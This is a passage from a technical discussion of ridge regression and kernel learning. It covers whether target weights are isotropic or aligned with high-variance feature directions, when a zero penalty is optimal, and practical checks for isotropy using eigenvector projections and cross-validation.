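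In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) used the tangent kernel of a convolutional network to measure how fast eigenvalues and targets decay on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images. In the notation of the previous section, the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−a) and the signal variance in direction i as i^(−b), so isotropy means a = b and alignment means b > a. Both power laws fitted well, and Simon and colleagues describe the two exponents as similar.

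Simon and colleagues estimated a from how 1/tr(K⁻¹) falls with n, where K is the matrix of kernel values at the training points, and b from how the test error of an unpenalised fit falls with n. On artificial data with a = 1.1 and b = 1.3, these estimates were 1.13 and 1.30. They did not fit the exponents directly to the eigenvalues and coefficients of the data because that method is unreliable. On 2,000 of the artificial samples, direct fits gave 0.90 and 1.37, a gap of 0.47 when the true gap was 0.20, so a researcher using them would have greatly overstated the alignment.

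Their theory connects the exponents to the best penalty. For large n, and among penalties of zero or more, zero is best exactly when

relative noise ≤ (b − a)/(a(a − 1)),

where the relative noise is σ² divided by the error of an unpenalised fit to noiseless data at the same n. With a = 1.3 and b = 1.5, the threshold is 0.51. With a = b it is zero, so under isotropy any noise at all calls for a positive penalty.

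On the image sets, the best fits had almost no training error, which Simon and colleagues take to confirm that the tasks meet this condition. But they also found that the images need no noise term. Without noise, an isotropic prior also makes a penalty of zero optimal, and b slightly below a gives nearly the same result. If a = 1.3 and b = 1.25, for instance, the best fit's training error is only 1.8% of its test error. When they added label noise, the best fit did not fit the training data exactly, as would happen under isotropy and, with enough noise, under alignment too. For these kernels and labels, then, isotropy is a decent first approximation, and the low training error is not evidence against it.

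The contrast with Kobak and colleagues' MNIST result may come from differences in the kernels, targets and sample sizes. Isotropy depends on both the target and the features, so the same digits can be aligned with one kernel and not with another.

### Testing isotropy on one data set

A simple check works even when p exceeds n. Let uᵢ be the i-th eigenvector of the n × n matrix XXᵀ/n and sᵢ its eigenvalue. Under an isotropic prior and independent noise of equal variance,

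E[(uᵢᵀy)²] = σ² + (r²/γ) sᵢ.

One can therefore project the responses onto each eigenvector and plot the squared projections against the eigenvalues. If the true weights are isotropic, the points should scatter around a straight line. Stark and Steinberger's estimates of σ² and r² are the intercept and γ times the slope of the least-squares line through these points. If the true weights are larger in high-variance directions, the points tend to curve upwards instead.

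In Kobak and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 features, the curvature would be unmistakable. The leading eigenvalue is about 117, and the other 63 average about 16. The squared projection is about 630 on the leading eigenvector and about 1.1 on each of the others. A straight line with a nonnegative intercept that fits the other 63 would give an expected value of at most about 8 on the leading eigenvector.

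Weaker alignment is much harder to detect. With Gaussian weights and noise, each squared projection has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean. Splitting 64 points into a high-variance and a low-variance half leaves an uncertainty of about 25% in each half's average and about 35% in their ratio. Using several responses to the same features helps only to the extent that the responses are independent.

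A large γ makes matters worse, because the nonzero eigenvalues bunch together. For uncorrelated features with γ = 75, the largest is only 1.6 times the smallest. Separating the slope from the intercept is then difficult, and detecting a bend is harder still, which is one reason heritability studies need thousands of people.

Structured noise can also look like alignment. If people of different ancestry live in different environments, the environment affects the responses along the leading eigenvectors of the genotypes, and the plot bends upwards even if the true weights are isotropic. Undetected relatives who share a household cause the same problem.

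Prediction on held-out data is a second check. An analyst can compute the penalty γσ̂²/r̂² that isotropy implies and compare its cross-validated error with that of other penalties, including negative ones smaller in magnitude than the lowest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n in every training fold. The comparison can also include penalties that weight directions by a power of their feature variance, as Wu and Xu suggest. If another penalty predicts clearly better, the departure from isotropy is large enough to matter in practice. If none does, the weights may still be anisotropic in ways the sample is too small to reveal.

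No such test can measure the weights along directions that the training data leave out. With 64 rats and 3,116 genes, at least 3,052 independent directions in weight space have no effect on the training responses. More unlabelled samples would show how much the features vary along those directions, but measuring the size of the weights requires more responses.
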